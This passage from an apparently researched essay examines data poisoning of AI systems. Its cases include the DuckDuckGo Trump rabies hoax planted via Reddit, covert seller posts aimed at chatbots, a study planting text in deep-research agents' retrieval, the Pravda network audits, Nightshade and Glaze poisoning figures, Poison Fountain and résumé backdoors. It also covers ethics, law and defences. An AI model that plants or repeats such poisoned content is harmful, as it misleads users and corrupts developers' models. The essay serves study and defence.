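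Companies use the same method for profit. Germain found AI tools relying on sponsored content for financial advice and on a company's fake study for reviews of a medical product. He also cites research in which ChatGPT, when asked for the best product in a category, used a company's own ranking of itself as number one in roughly 44% of cases. Such a ranking is biased but not necessarily false, so the 44% does not measure how often ChatGPT misinformed users.

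### The president and the rabies hoax

In June 2026, DuckDuckGo's AI search feature, Search Assist, showed users a false claim that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June. Futurism reported the error first and, according to Dellinger (2026) in *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died*, traced it to a Reddit forum whose members invent absurd news in the hope that AI models will repeat it. One of their favourite inventions was that Vice President JD Vance had died of rabies.

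Sources differ on the forum's name. Dellinger, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1644* (2026) and Tom's Guide's *DuckDuckGo's AI falsely claimed Donald Trump died of rabies* call it r/poisonai, while Gray's *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) calls it r/poison. Gray and Tom's Guide both describe a group founded in January with about 45,000 members, so they almost certainly mean the same one, and r/poisonai is the correct name.

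They also disagree about how the joke reached the answer. Tom's Guide writes that DuckDuckGo's software took the story from Reddit, and that an official news channel called WKNA49 had also reported it. According to the AI Incident Database, the answer linked to a WKNA49 article, which the database describes as false, and to an ABC News report. The ABC report was about an Ohio man who had died of rabies and didn't mention Trump. Gray quotes a forum post with the same date of death and some of the same details as the WKNA49 article. The joke therefore most likely spread from Reddit to WKNA49, a website that looked like a local broadcaster's, and from there to Search Assist.

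The evidence that the false answer came from retrieval rather than training is stronger here than in most cases. DuckDuckGo explains in its help pages that Search Assist scans the web, writes a short answer from what it finds and links to one or two sources. One of the links in this answer led to the hoax. DuckDuckGo relies on other companies' models, and Dellinger lists Claude 4.5 Haiku and Mistral Small 3 among them. Both came out in 2025, so neither can have learned in training about a death dated June 2026. DuckDuckGo said somebody had "deliberately tricked" the feature, and it corrected the answer soon after the first reports without needing to retrain a model.

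Several accounts nevertheless call the episode data poisoning. The OECD's *DuckDuckGo AI Spreads False Trump Death Story After Reddit Data Poisoning*, an AI-written summary, attributes the answer to "poisoned training or input data". There is some evidence of poisoned input data but none of poisoned training data.

Even for Trump, one of the most heavily covered people in the world, a planted claim can face little competition, depending on what the user asks. Futurism's screenshot shows the question "when did trump die of rabies". Very few pages combine those words, and most of them presumably belonged to the joke. The question is also phrased as if he had died. Gray reports that the tool gave the same answer when users asked whether the president was dead, a question it should be less likely to get wrong, but includes no example.

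### Sellers in a health forum

Companies that sell products have more reason than pranksters to keep trying to influence chatbots. In June 2026 the moderators of r/biohackers, a Reddit forum about supplements and experimental drugs, announced a ban on new posts about peptides and hormone replacement therapy. They told members that companies selling these products had been posting there covertly so that chatbots would pick up the posts, according to 404 Media's *Companies Are Using Reddit to Manipulate ChatGPT and Google AI Search*. 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* reports similar complaints from Wikipedia editors and the moderators of other forums.

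The test for distinguishing training from retrieval can't be applied to this case, because the moderators described companies' posts, not a chatbot's answers. OECD's *AI-Driven Spam Campaigns Manipulate Reddit to Influence Chatbot Outputs*, another machine-written summary, states that the campaign distorts chatbots' answers. That is plausible, but the moderators' complaint is evidence only of an attempt to distort them.

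### How often a planted comment gets through

Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, all at Cornell, measured how well such an attempt would work against deep-research agents, which turn a user's question into many web searches and write a report with sources. The searches often return the same pages, which makes the agents easier to mislead, even though an attacker can't predict the searches and the agent reads many pages. The researchers put 176 questions on 11 topics to three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, and found that between 17% and 23% of the retrieved pages came from sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia. For each system, in at least 10 of the 11 topics, a page from one of these sites came up for more than one question. One YouTube video came up for 11 different questions about the same kind of product.

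They then simulated the planting without posting anything online. Whenever a search returned the page that had come up most often for that topic, their software added about 13 words praising an invented product or service to the search engine's short extract of the page. The table gives the results as percentages.

| System | Searches returned the planted text | Report cited the page | Report named the invented product | Named it, among runs where the text was returned |
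|---|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6 | 60.6 | 30.7 | 50.6 |
| STORM | 76.2 | 55.2 | 37.1 | 48.6 |
| OmniThink | 57.4 | 34.4 | 21.7 | 37.8 |

The study's abstract gives 38–51% as the share of reports that cited the planted content. The detailed results show that this range excludes runs in which the search never returned the text. Over all runs, 22–37% of reports named the invented product.

When the software added the planted text to the end of full Reddit threads instead of short extracts, that text accounted for between 0.5% and 3.9% of what the agents retrieved. The invented product still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports. Dilution offers limited protection because an agent that has read a page may pick out any sentence that answers the question.

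The planted text's success depended heavily on the topic. When searches returned it, an invented roadside assistance service appeared in 45% to 100% of reports, depending on the system, and an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. For questions about weight-loss supplements, the searches never returned the planted text, because hardly any user-written pages came up repeatedly. After moderators had complained about covert promotion, the researchers ran another 460 questions, adapted from supplement forums, through Co-STORM. In 46 of its reports (10%), it recommended a nonexistent compound.

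These experiments involved no retraining, so they measure retrieval alone. The results may somewhat overstate what a real attacker could achieve. Zhang and colleagues took the pages from the agents' own searches, whereas an attacker would have to guess which pages an agent retrieves. A real comment would also have to get past moderators and into the search engine's index. On the other hand, the researchers always put the planted text at the end, where it has the least influence.

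The researchers couldn't attack commercial agents without publishing false content, so they only counted which sources those agents cite. User-written pages made up 12.1% of the citations from Google's Gemini Deep Research but just 3 of 748 (0.4%) from OpenAI's equivalent. This suggests that exposure varies widely between products, but it doesn't establish that OpenAI's agent is safe, since an agent may read pages that it doesn't cite. The three open systems all ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and a stronger model might be less likely to accept claims about an unfamiliar product.

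### The dispute over the Pravda network

The largest suspected attempt to influence chatbots involves the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin news in dozens of languages. The sites have few human readers but published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024. Some researchers therefore suspect the articles are meant for crawlers, and call the practice "LLM grooming".

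NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims that the network had spread, in an audit published in March 2025. For each claim it wrote one neutral question, one that assumed the claim was true, and one written as if by a user who openly wanted help with disinformation. Of the 450 answers, about 33% repeated the false claim, and 56 linked directly to articles from the network.

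Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues reached a different conclusion in a smaller audit of four chatbots, published in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* in August 2025. They found that 5% of the answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites, often with a warning that the claim was disputed. The references mostly appeared where reliable outlets had published little on the subject. The researchers argue that these gaps, known as data voids, explain why chatbots cite the network, and that there is little evidence of successful grooming.

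The two audits differ more on false claims than on sources. NewsGuard's 56 links amount to 12% of its answers, not far from the 8% in the later audit. Much of the remaining disagreement probably comes from the questions, because NewsGuard asked only about falsehoods that the network was known to promote, and two-thirds of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for propaganda.

Suppose a chatbot repeats a falsehood in 30% of answers to questions about obscure planted claims and in 2% of answers to ordinary questions about the war in Ukraine. An audit that uses only the first kind of question will give a rate of 30%, while one that uses the first kind for a tenth of its questions and the second kind for the rest will give 4.8%. Each figure is correct for its audit, but estimating the rate for real users requires knowing how often they ask each kind of question.

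In October 2025 the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, put 300 questions about the war to four chatbots in five languages, deliberately varying the wording from neutral to malicious. About 18% of the answers cited sources linked to the Russian state, and the share rose steadily from just over 10% for neutral questions to about 25% for malicious ones. This supports the suspicion that wording accounts for part of the gap between the earlier audits. The 18% isn't comparable with NewsGuard's 33%, because the institute counted sources beyond the Pravda network and an answer can cite a Russian outlet without endorsing it.

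Data voids and deliberate flooding are compatible explanations. A publisher that puts out millions of articles will fill many gaps, whether or not it means to, just as Germain filled one with a single page. It is still disputed whether the network has also changed what models learn. The links in NewsGuard's audit suggest retrieval, but it is unknown how the claims reached answers without links. To test for learning, an auditor would have to switch search off and compare models trained before and after the network expanded, using neutral questions about claims that appear almost nowhere else.

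### From single cases to rates

A documented answer proves that a system in public use repeated a planted claim at least once. It is weak evidence of how often this happens, partly because one event can generate many reports. The AI Incident Database lists three articles about the rabies answer, and the later coverage goes back to Futurism's discovery. Failed attempts are also rarely reported. Notopoulos's failed attempt was reported because she is a journalist who was trying to beat another journalist's hoax.

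The press is also more likely to report falsehoods that a chatbot retrieves than ones it learned in training. A retrieved falsehood often comes with a link that a reporter can follow to its author, and it may appear while the hoax is still recent. A falsehood learned in training would surface months later without a source, and anyone who can't inspect the training data would be unable to tell it from the model's other mistakes. The small number of confirmed training cases among chatbots is therefore weak evidence that such cases are rare.

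## What contributors owe, and whether poisoning can be justified as protest

Most people whose false statements end up in a chatbot's answers never meant to influence any chatbot. How much blame they deserve depends on what they could foresee, who was likely to be harmed, and whether they were honest with their human readers.

### Four kinds of contributor

Someone who sincerely tells a forum that camels store water in their humps owes its readers ordinary care, and would owe them more if the subject were a child's medicine. The writer can't know whether a crawler will save the reply or a developer will train on it. A reply on an obscure subject may influence a model more, but it is also more likely to mislead the forum's readers, who have little else to check it against. The writer therefore owes little beyond care towards those readers. A later correction can reach new readers and new crawls,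 although old copies remain in archives.

Jokes and fiction depend on context, which software can strip away. The Reddit user who joked about putting glue in pizza sauce could not have foreseen that Google's AI Overviews would repeat the advice 11 years later, but someone who posts a similar joke today could. Wilkowski (2026), in *AI poisoning*, reports that in February AI Overviews was still describing Sir Mewlington Von Pissbreath as a cat that wears a top hat and speaks Cantonese. Believing this hurts nobody, but believing a joke about drug doses could hurt someone. Still, satirists can't reasonably write every line for software that treats jokes as fact, and readers would lose a lot if they tried.

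That defence covers jokes meant for people who will get them. Members of Reddit's r/poisonai, the source of the hoax about Donald Trump's death from rabies, invent news in the hope that AI models will repeat it to people who never see the forum. Those people don't know the news is invented, so being honest with the forum's readers isn't enough.

A company that covertly praises its own pills in a health forum deceives readers before any model is involved. It can foresee that they may buy something useless or harmful, and a chatbot that repeats the claim misleads more people. Robbie Fordyce of Monash University told Gray that the same activity might be poisoning or a brand campaign, depending on one's perspective. The techniques overlap, but a company that makes accurate claims under its own name deceives nobody, even if it hopes that chatbots will repeat them.

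Someone who poisons data in protest intends the effect on the model. Human readers may lose nothing, because an altered picture looks much the same to them and they never see text that is visible only to crawlers. The poisoning puts the developer and its users at risk, and most of those users have no part in the dispute. Whether the protest is justified therefore depends on what it achieves and whom it harms, not on whether the contributor is honest with human readers.

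### Altered pictures

Researchers at the University of Chicago built the two best-known protest tools, Glaze and Nightshade. *Glaze* (Shan, Cryan and colleagues, 2023) is designed to stop people from copying an artist's style, which they can do by fine-tuning an image generator on about 20 of the artist's pictures. It makes barely noticeable changes to each picture that cause the generator to represent its style as a different one, and so to learn the wrong style. In the developers' survey, 93% of artists rated the protection as successful. The figure was 87.2% when an artist had treated only a quarter of their online pictures.

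In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024), Hönig, Rando and colleagues found the protection much weaker. Just switching to another common fine-tuning program reduced it considerably. They also used standard image-processing tools to clean protected pictures by ten artists, then trained generators on the results. People recruited online compared the generators' imitations with imitations based on unprotected pictures. The best cleaning methods could produce work of indistinguishable quality. Probably few of the judges were artists, because most artists the researchers approached were reluctant to take part.

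Glaze's developers responded with a version that resists those methods. But an update can't protect a picture that a mimic has already downloaded, so the mimic can wait for a better cleaning method. Glaze may still stop people who won't make the effort to remove it.

Nightshade is a tool against companies that train image generators on work they haven't licensed. Shan, Ding and colleagues, who describe it in *Nightshade* (2023), hope to make such training risky enough that developers respect opt-outs and negotiate licences. A Nightshade picture captioned "dog" still looks like a dog to people, but a generator represents it as something else, such as a cat. After training on enough of these pictures, the generator draws cats when users ask for dogs. When the training data included 100 altered pictures for a subject, the open model Stable Diffusion XL drew that subject wrongly 85% of the time.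 Poisoning a subject such as "dog" also led to wrong images for closely related subjects, such as "puppy".

A hundred altered pictures would not always be enough. In this experiment, the researchers updated an existing model with 100,000 clean pictures. About 0.1% of captions in typical training data mention dogs, so the update would contain roughly 100 clean dog pictures, no more than the number of altered ones. When Shan and colleagues trained models from scratch, the number of altered pictures needed rose in proportion to the number of clean pictures on the subject, and averaged 2% of it. In LAION-Aesthetic, a collection of 600 million captioned pictures, "fantasy" and closely related terms account for 0.047%, or 282,000 pictures. At 2%, an attack on that subject would take 5,640 altered pictures. Unlike ordinary subjects, the rare triggers in the 250-document experiment have no clean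 examples to compete with.

The researchers also poisoned 250 subjects at once, and the model became bad at drawing everything. At 100 pictures per subject, that is 25,000 altered pictures. If the update again included 100,000 clean pictures, a fifth of its data was poisoned.

Shan and colleagues tested several defences against Nightshade. One, a standard check of whether pictures match their captions, detected fewer than half of the altered pictures. The researchers added that even a perfect detector would help artists, since a developer who discards the pictures isn't training on them.

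LightShed, a later tool, weakens that argument because it makes the pictures usable again. In tests by Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (*LightShed*, 2025), it identified 99.98% of Nightshade pictures, raised no false alarms and removed the alterations. According to *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed suppresses the content of the picture, amplifies the regular pattern that the protection tool leaves behind, and subtracts its estimate of that pattern.

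People have downloaded Glaze and Nightshade almost nine million times, according to the University of Cambridge, whose researchers helped develop LightShed. But none of these experiments shows that Nightshade has changed a commercial image generator, because the experimenters trained the affected models themselves and added the altered pictures directly to the training data.

### Poisoned pages, crawler traps and Reddit groups

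Poison Fountain, the service that feeds corrupted text and code to crawlers, started in January 2026. *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the project's website calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and states, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". An unnamed insider told The Register that the project's members work for major US AI companies, and described the project as a weapon. Unlike Nightshade's developers, the project isn't asking for licences, so an AI company couldn't satisfy it by paying for data.

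When Poison Fountain launched, Landymore wrote that it was unclear how many sites would take part and whether AI companies could easily filter out the material. Crawlers have since collected some of it, and how much survives curation varies widely between pipelines. But there is no public evidence that Poison Fountain has changed a commercial model.

Crawler traps such as Nepenthes have the more modest aim of wasting a crawler's time and bandwidth, which they can do even if no developer trains on their pages. Few of these pages seem to reach a training set. The experiments with random tokens suggest that small amounts would do little harm if the pages are gibberish. Crawler operators can also limit how many pages they collect from one site.

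According to Gray, Reddit's r/poisonai presents itself as a place to discuss data poisoning and AI scrapers. The rabies hoax shows that such a group can affect a commercial product through retrieval, but nobody has shown that the hoax changed what a model learned. Reddit told Gray that it uses language models to detect coordinated fake behaviour, and that recent improvements block 23 million spam views a day and have caught about 25,000 fake posts and comments. These are the company's own figures for spam in general, so they don't measure how well it deals with deliberate hoaxes.

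### Contributors' legal exposure

The EU's AI Act requires measures to prevent and detect data poisoning, but the legal position of individuals who poison data is less clear, according to three Monash University academics in an article carried by Stuff (2026). They think criminal penalties may apply under US or UK computer misuse laws.

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who knowingly transmit information or code and thereby intentionally damage a computer without authorisation, where damage includes impairing the integrity of data. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990 covers people who knowingly commit an unauthorised act, either intending to impair a program or the reliability of data or being reckless about whether they do. Both laws are older than models trained on the web. A prosecutor would have to argue that somebody who publishes a page is acting on a developer's computer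 without permission, even though the developer's own crawler fetched the page. It is uncertain whether a court would accept this.

The prosecutor would also need to prove intent or, in the UK, at least recklessness. This should protect people who make honest mistakes and most people who are joking. A campaign's public statement that it wants to damage AI systems would make intent easier to prove.

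Terms of service normally bind only people who have accepted them. The Monash academics expect interference with a model to breach AI companies' terms. That matters to a user who rates a chatbot's answers dishonestly, but a painter without an account may not have agreed to any terms. Forums such as Reddit have their own rules. Reddit's policy, as its spokesperson described it to Gray, prohibits AI-generated content that deliberately misleads people about real events, which doesn't obviously cover an absurd story that somebody wrote by hand.

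Sellers face more specific rules. Since October 2024, a US Federal Trade Commission rule has prohibited businesses from writing, selling or knowingly buying reviews by people who don't exist or haven't used the product. Courts can impose civil penalties for knowing violations. The commission doesn't have to show that the reviews affected a model, because the rule concerns deceived consumers. A covert post in a health forum may not count as a review, but it could count as a testimonial, which the rule also covers, or fall under the general US ban on deceptive business practices.

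### The argument over civil disobedience

The case for poisoning as protest starts with consent. For their work on Glaze, Shan and colleagues surveyed 1,207 people, 96% of them artists. Most said a major concern was that companies copied existing work without permission or payment, not just that AI art existed. Of the artists, 97% expected AI mimicry to reduce some artists' job security. Professional artists passed the survey on to their own groups, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. The results also can't show what people who write reviews or forum posts think.

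Artists' legal remedies are weak. Companies can ignore an opt-out, and outsiders cannot reliably check whether they did. Lawsuits take years. Copyright protects a particular picture but not a style, so an artist may have no claim against a generator that imitates her without copying any one work. Thomson, a lecturer in visual communication, suggests that data poisoning may be better understood as an innovative response to an intrusion on the moral rights of artists and users. He compares it with make-up patterns that artists designed to defeat facial recognition.

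The Monash academics connect this with civil disobedience, which the philosopher John Rawls considered a stabilising device in a constitutional system, though illegal by definition. They argue that poisoning AI companies' data may be ethical civil disobedience if the companies operate with state approval in ways that affect people's rights to privacy, copyright or safe work.

Poisoning often doesn't fit Rawls's own account, however. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he describes civil disobedience as a public, nonviolent and political act by people who accept the legal consequences and aim to persuade the majority that a law or policy is unjust. Rosa Parks, whom the academics cite, openly refused to give up her bus seat, and the police arrested her. Poisoners usually act in secret. The academics also compare them to hotel workers who put salt in sugar bowls, which is a closer match, but those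 workers are committing sabotage that harms the guests first.

Defenders can reply that some of these protests are open. Shan and colleagues published their work on Nightshade and told Google, Meta, Stability AI and OpenAI about it beforehand. An artist can announce that she has altered every picture in her gallery, and the announcement helps, because a deterrent works only if developers know about it. Poison meant to damage a model works best if developers don't notice it, so openness suits artists who want companies to stop copying their work much better than it suits Poison Fountain.

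Harm to bystanders is a more serious objection. The Monash academics concede that people trust AI systems too much, so poisoning could contribute to the harms it is meant to resist. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* presents models in hospitals and banks as a greater concern than commercial chatbots, because the former often learn from narrower data and undergo fewer checks.

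Protesters who poison training data share the blame for the harm that results, even though they can rightly point out that a company is responsible for what it sells and that chatbots make mistakes without any help. If a protester plants false medical advice and a patient follows it, the developer should have caught the error, but the protester is still at fault for planting it.

Poisoning may also harm small projects more than large companies. A large developer can pay for filtering, license data or build its own version of LightShed. University groups and volunteers have less money and often depend on public crawls and published pipelines. But *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) concludes that larger platforms may be more vulnerable to coordinated users, and in the 250-document experiment, larger models didn't need more poisoned documents. Neither result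 accounts for what large companies filter out.

If poison doesn't get into commercial models, it harms few of their users, but it also puts little pressure on the companies. Poisoning would be hardest to defend if large companies removed the poison and small projects trained on it. Wilkowski doubts that poisoning counts as resistance to the exploitation of creative work, even though manipulating AI systems is often easy. TechRadar similarly argues that making AI worse won't make the future better.

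Supporters of protest can fairly ask what else artists should do, since many have already tried lawful means. The Concept Art Association, for example, raised over $200,000 and filed a class action in the United States. Slow courts are a good reason to look for other forms of pressure, but a protest is justified only if it is directed at the companies and has some chance of affecting them.

### One's own work and shared places

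The Monash academics list Wikipedia edits and Reddit jokes alongside Glaze and Nightshade as ways to poison data, but these methods are morally very different. When an artist applies Glaze to her own pictures, they look nearly the same to human viewers, and the change affects only people who train models on them. A developer can avoid the problem by not using her pictures.

A crawler trap on the owner's own website can meet the same standard. If the owner's robots.txt file tells crawlers to stay out of the trap, only those that ignore the instruction will enter.

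Nightshade is harder to judge, because its effects spread beyond the artist's work. When Shan and colleagues poisoned "fantasy art", the model also failed to imitate the fantasy artist Michael Whelan, whose name the altered data didn't target. Nightshade also affects users who have done nothing wrong, such as those who ask for a dog and get a cat. The harm is usually minor, though. A captioning program still often named the true subject of altered pictures, which matters to blind people who rely on such descriptions.

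Code with hidden errors can do more damage, even if it comes from the protester's own website. A model that learned the errors might repeat them in a program for somebody who has never heard of the protest.

The case for planting falsehoods on Wikipedia or in a forum is much weaker, because a grievance against an AI company doesn't justify deceiving the site's readers. Human readers see the falsehoods first, and volunteers have to find and remove them. A developer can't prevent this harm by respecting opt-outs or paying for licences, since the falsehoods are already misleading people on the site.

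### Acting together, or withholding data

Contributors can also influence a model by coordinating changes to their own data. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, calculated how large a group must be to succeed. Suppose freelancers add an unusual mark to their résumés so that a platform's software will connect the mark with a desirable skill. Let ξ be the share of ordinary résumés that would match the marked ones by chance, and *S* the success rate the group wants. For a classifier that fits its data perfectly, the group is large enough if its share of all résumés is at least

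ξ / (1 − *S* + ξ)

For 90% success with a mark that occurs in one in 1,000 ordinary résumés, this is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. With a mark that occurs in one in 10,000, it is about 0.1%. A rare mark, like a rare trigger, helps because few ordinary examples contradict it.

Hardt and colleagues tested the idea by training a language model on 25,000 résumés from a freelancing platform. When they changed both the text and the skill label, fewer than 125 résumés (0.5%) were enough to control the model's output. When they changed only the text, they needed about 10% of the résumés that already had the target skill, or between 1% and 5% of all résumés, depending on the skill. Even then, the change didn't consistently make the target skill the model's first choice.

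Technically, this is a backdoor. Hardt and colleagues don't consider it adversarial, because people are legitimately pursuing their own interests. That defence is stronger for the text-only method. Changing the label may mean claiming a skill the freelancer doesn't have, which misleads clients as well as the software. In this experiment, a group that kept its labels truthful had to be several times larger than one that changed them.

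Some collective action involves no false information. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) studied music listeners who coordinate changes to their playlists to make an underrepresented artist more visible. One playlist has little effect, but many together can change what a platform recommends, and recommendations for other users stay largely the same. *Performative Prediction* (2023) mentions research on a similar strategy for raising prices on ride-hailing platforms. Passengers might object to this strategy because they would pay the higher prices.

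Separate groups can interfere with each other. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), a group that achieved nearly 100% of its aim alone sometimes dropped to nearly 25% when a second group was active. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) provides bounds that let a group estimate its influence with only partial knowledge of the others' sizes and strategies. *Sync or Sink* (2025) adds that members may not carry out the plan exactly. Protest campaigns without a common plan are likely to have both problems.

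People may also leave the work to others. In Hardt and colleagues' simple model, joining costs *c*, members get a benefit *S*, and people who stay out still get a share γ of it. Joining pays only if

*S* > *c* / (1 − γ)

Suppose the largest possible benefit is 1 and the burden of joining is 0.1. If outsiders get half of the benefit, a person gains by joining once *S* exceeds 0.2. If they get 95% of it, *S* would have to exceed 2, which is impossible. A campaign for licences that would pay all artists has this problem, so it needs people who join out of conviction.

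Contributors who don't want to alter their data can withhold it, which researchers call a data strike. Hardt and colleagues cite earlier work by Vincent and colleagues on how effective these strikes can be. A strike adds no false data, but a small one has little effect on a model with plenty of similar data. If sampling error falls with the square root of the number of examples, losing a random 10% of them raises the error by only about 5%. A strike by the few people who write about a rare disease or draw in an unusual style would matter more, because developers can't easily replace their work. A strike can't remove copies that developers already have, and it also keeps the work from human readers.

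People who withhold their data in protest also bear much of the harm themselves. In the Glaze survey, over 95% of the artists posted their work online, and 53% of those had reduced or removed their online work or expected to do so. Of that group, 55% believed that a smaller online presence would significantly affect their careers.

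## What platforms and developers owe, and which safeguards work

Contributors control only their own posts, but platforms and developers handle everyone's and can stop bad data at several points between posting and the finished model. A platform can delete a planted comment in seconds, though it can't tell whether the comment would have affected a model. If a developer discovers a comment's effect only after training, removing it may be expensive.

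### Accounts, rate limits and moderation

Graf and colleagues installed WordPress, a common program for running websites, on their own computers with its default settings, and were able to post comments without an account using three different automated methods. WordPress was present on 85.2% of the pages with comments in their sample, so requiring an account by default could shut anonymous bots out of many sites at once. It would also put off honest visitors who don't want to register, and it wouldn't stop an attacker who registers accounts in bulk.

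Site owners can also limit how often anyone may post and use moderation tools that flag repetitive comments. These measures work best against an attacker who floods a single site. An attacker who needs about 190,000 attempts to get 250 comments into a training set can spread them over thousands of sites and leave only a few on each, so a limit of ten comments an hour would never take effect. A spam filter that serves many sites has a better chance of detecting the pattern. Graf and colleagues recommend these measures but didn't test them on live sites.

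Human moderators can miss planted comments too. In 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used registered accounts to post more than 1,000 comments written by language models on r/changemyview, a debate forum on Reddit. The moderators found out when the researchers told them.

Reverting a bad edit protects later readers and later crawls, and bots on Wikipedia revert some vandalism faster than any person could. If a crawler copies each page once a month at a random moment, it has a 1 in 720 chance of copying a false edit that lasts an hour and a 1 in 10 chance of copying one that lasts three days. An attacker who knows the schedule, as with Wikipedia's snapshots, can make the edit just before the page is copied.

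### Treating comments, sources and changes differently

Because curation software mostly judges whole pages, Graf and colleagues suggest three changes:

- Text extraction could separate comments from the main text, then drop them or filter them more strictly.
- Filters could flag pages where anyone can post without an account, or give them less weight.
- Developers could compare copies of a page from successive crawls and treat it as riskier if new user-written text has appeared.

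No one seems to have published a test of these proposals. A test wouldn't be hard to arrange, since Graf and colleagues could run their saved pages with planted comments through a modified pipeline.

These measures have different likely drawbacks. Dropping comments would lose little from a news site but would remove the useful part of a question-and-answer forum. Giving less weight to open comment sections would penalise small blogs whose owners moderate carefully by hand. Comparing copies of a page would flag every lively discussion, because new comments are normal there. Comparison might work better if the developer accepted a comment only when it was still there at the next crawl, after moderators had had time to remove it.

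*AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, recommends keeping a cryptographically signed, uneditable log of where data came from and every later change to it. If a website turns out to have hosted planted pages, a developer with such a log can find out which training runs used them. But a signature proves only that a file hasn't changed since somebody signed it, so a signed file can still contain false statements. Crawled web pages also have no agreed original version to compare a copy with.

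For crawled data, the NSA recommends checking for consensus, for example by trusting a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This makes an attacker's work harder, but it doesn't catch mistakes that many sites share. Such a check would accept the false claim that camels store water in their humps and reject a zoologist's correction that appears on only one site.

### What a filter throws away

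Suppose a filter catches 99% of bad documents and wrongly drops 1% of good ones. The table shows what it does to a collection of 10 million documents.

| Share of bad documents | Bad documents dropped | Good documents dropped | Bad documents left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 990,000 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 99,000 | 99,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 9,900 | 99,900 | 100 |
| 0.01% | 990 | 99,990 | 10 |

If *b* is the share of bad documents in the collection, the share of bad documents among those dropped is

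0.99*b* / [0.99*b* + 0.01(1 − *b*)]

In the last row this comes to about 1%, so the filter discards roughly 100 good documents for every bad one.

This can still be worthwhile. Losing a random 1% of a large collection does little harm, and an attacker who needs 250 documents in the training set would have to get about 25,000 past the crawler and the other filters. But no known filter comes close to recognising 99% of false statements in fluent prose.

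People could check the flagged documents and keep the good ones, but at one minute each, the 100,980 documents in the last row would take about 1,700 hours. A faster option is to drop a document only if a second filter of the same quality also flags it. If the two filters make independent mistakes, they drop only about 1,000 good documents and still catch 980 bad ones. But if their developers trained them on similar examples, both will probably be wrong about the same documents, and their agreement will be little evidence that a document is bad.

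An average loss of 1% can also hide heavy losses in one kind of text. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues studied the list of banned words used to filter C4, a training set made from Common Crawl. The list removed 42% of the documents they classified as African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. It was meant to remove offensive text, but a poison filter that relies on unusual wording could easily have the same fault. FineWeb's filters have a similar fault with technical documentation.

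Graf and colleagues point out that in a language with few web pages, an attacker may find it easier to supply a large share of the text, and developers have the smallest supply of good text to spare.

Filters can also remove unusual claims that are true. In the early 1980s, Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, which contradicted most of the medical literature. A filter that compared each claim with the majority view would have removed their proposal. Developers can reduce this risk by giving doubtful documents less weight instead of deleting them, although this also leaves some poisoned data in the training set.

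### Estimating which raters to trust

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating raters' error rates without knowing the correct answers. They applied it to a group of anaesthetists who had assessed the same patients.

Suppose Ana, Ben and Carl each label the same 100 forum comments as abusive or acceptable, with these results:

| Votes | Comments |
|---|---|
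| All three agree | 47 |
| Ana disagrees with Ben and Carl | 11 |
| Ben disagrees with Ana and Carl | 21 |
| Carl disagrees with Ana and Ben | 21 |

The calculation can start by treating the majority as correct. On that basis Ana is right on 89 comments, and Ben and Carl on 79 each. The next step uses these figures to reconsider the 11 comments on which Ana stands alone. For simplicity, assume that both labels are equally common and that each rater has one error rate:

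- Ana right, the others wrong: 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039
- Ana wrong, the others right: 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069

The chance that Ana is right is 0.039 / (0.039 + 0.069), or 36%. The software does the same for the other comments, recalculates each rater's accuracy from these probabilities, and repeats both steps until the numbers stop changing. Ana's chance of being right in those 11 disputes rises to 46% in the next round, passes 50% in the one after, and settles at 78%. The estimated accuracies settle at 95% for Ana and 70% for the others. If these are correct, the majority vote gets 89 of the 100 comments right on average, and the new method gets 95.

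The method works because Ben and Carl each agree with Ana more often (68 comments) than with each other (58), as expected if Ana is the most reliable. Dawid and Skene's full version estimates a rater's error rate separately for each true category, so it can also identify a rater who misses abuse but never flags an acceptable comment.

The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. Suppose Ben and Carl both copy their labels from one chatbot that is right 70% of the time. They now agree on everything, and Ana disagrees with both on about 32 comments. The method estimates that Ben and Carl are always right and that Ana is right only 68% of the time. Developers can guard against this by including some comments that experts have already labelled, but experts cost more, and raters may learn to recognise the test items.

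Several people also have to label the same items, which costs at least three times as much as labeling each item once. That is affordable for a set of forum comments but rarely possible for thumbs-up ratings, because usually only one user has seen a given answer.

### Finding labels that are probably wrong

Confident learning, a method that Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang described in 2021, needs only one label per example. A developer trains a classifier on part of the data, uses it to predict the labels of the rest, and repeats this with different parts until every example has a prediction from a classifier that was not trained on it. The software then calculates a threshold for each category. For "abusive", this is the average probability of abuse that the classifier gives to comments labelled abusive. If the average is 0.7, a comment labelled acceptable but given a 0.85 probability of abuse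 counts as a likely mistake, whereas one given 0.6 does not. Separate thresholds allow for a classifier that is more confident about some categories than others.

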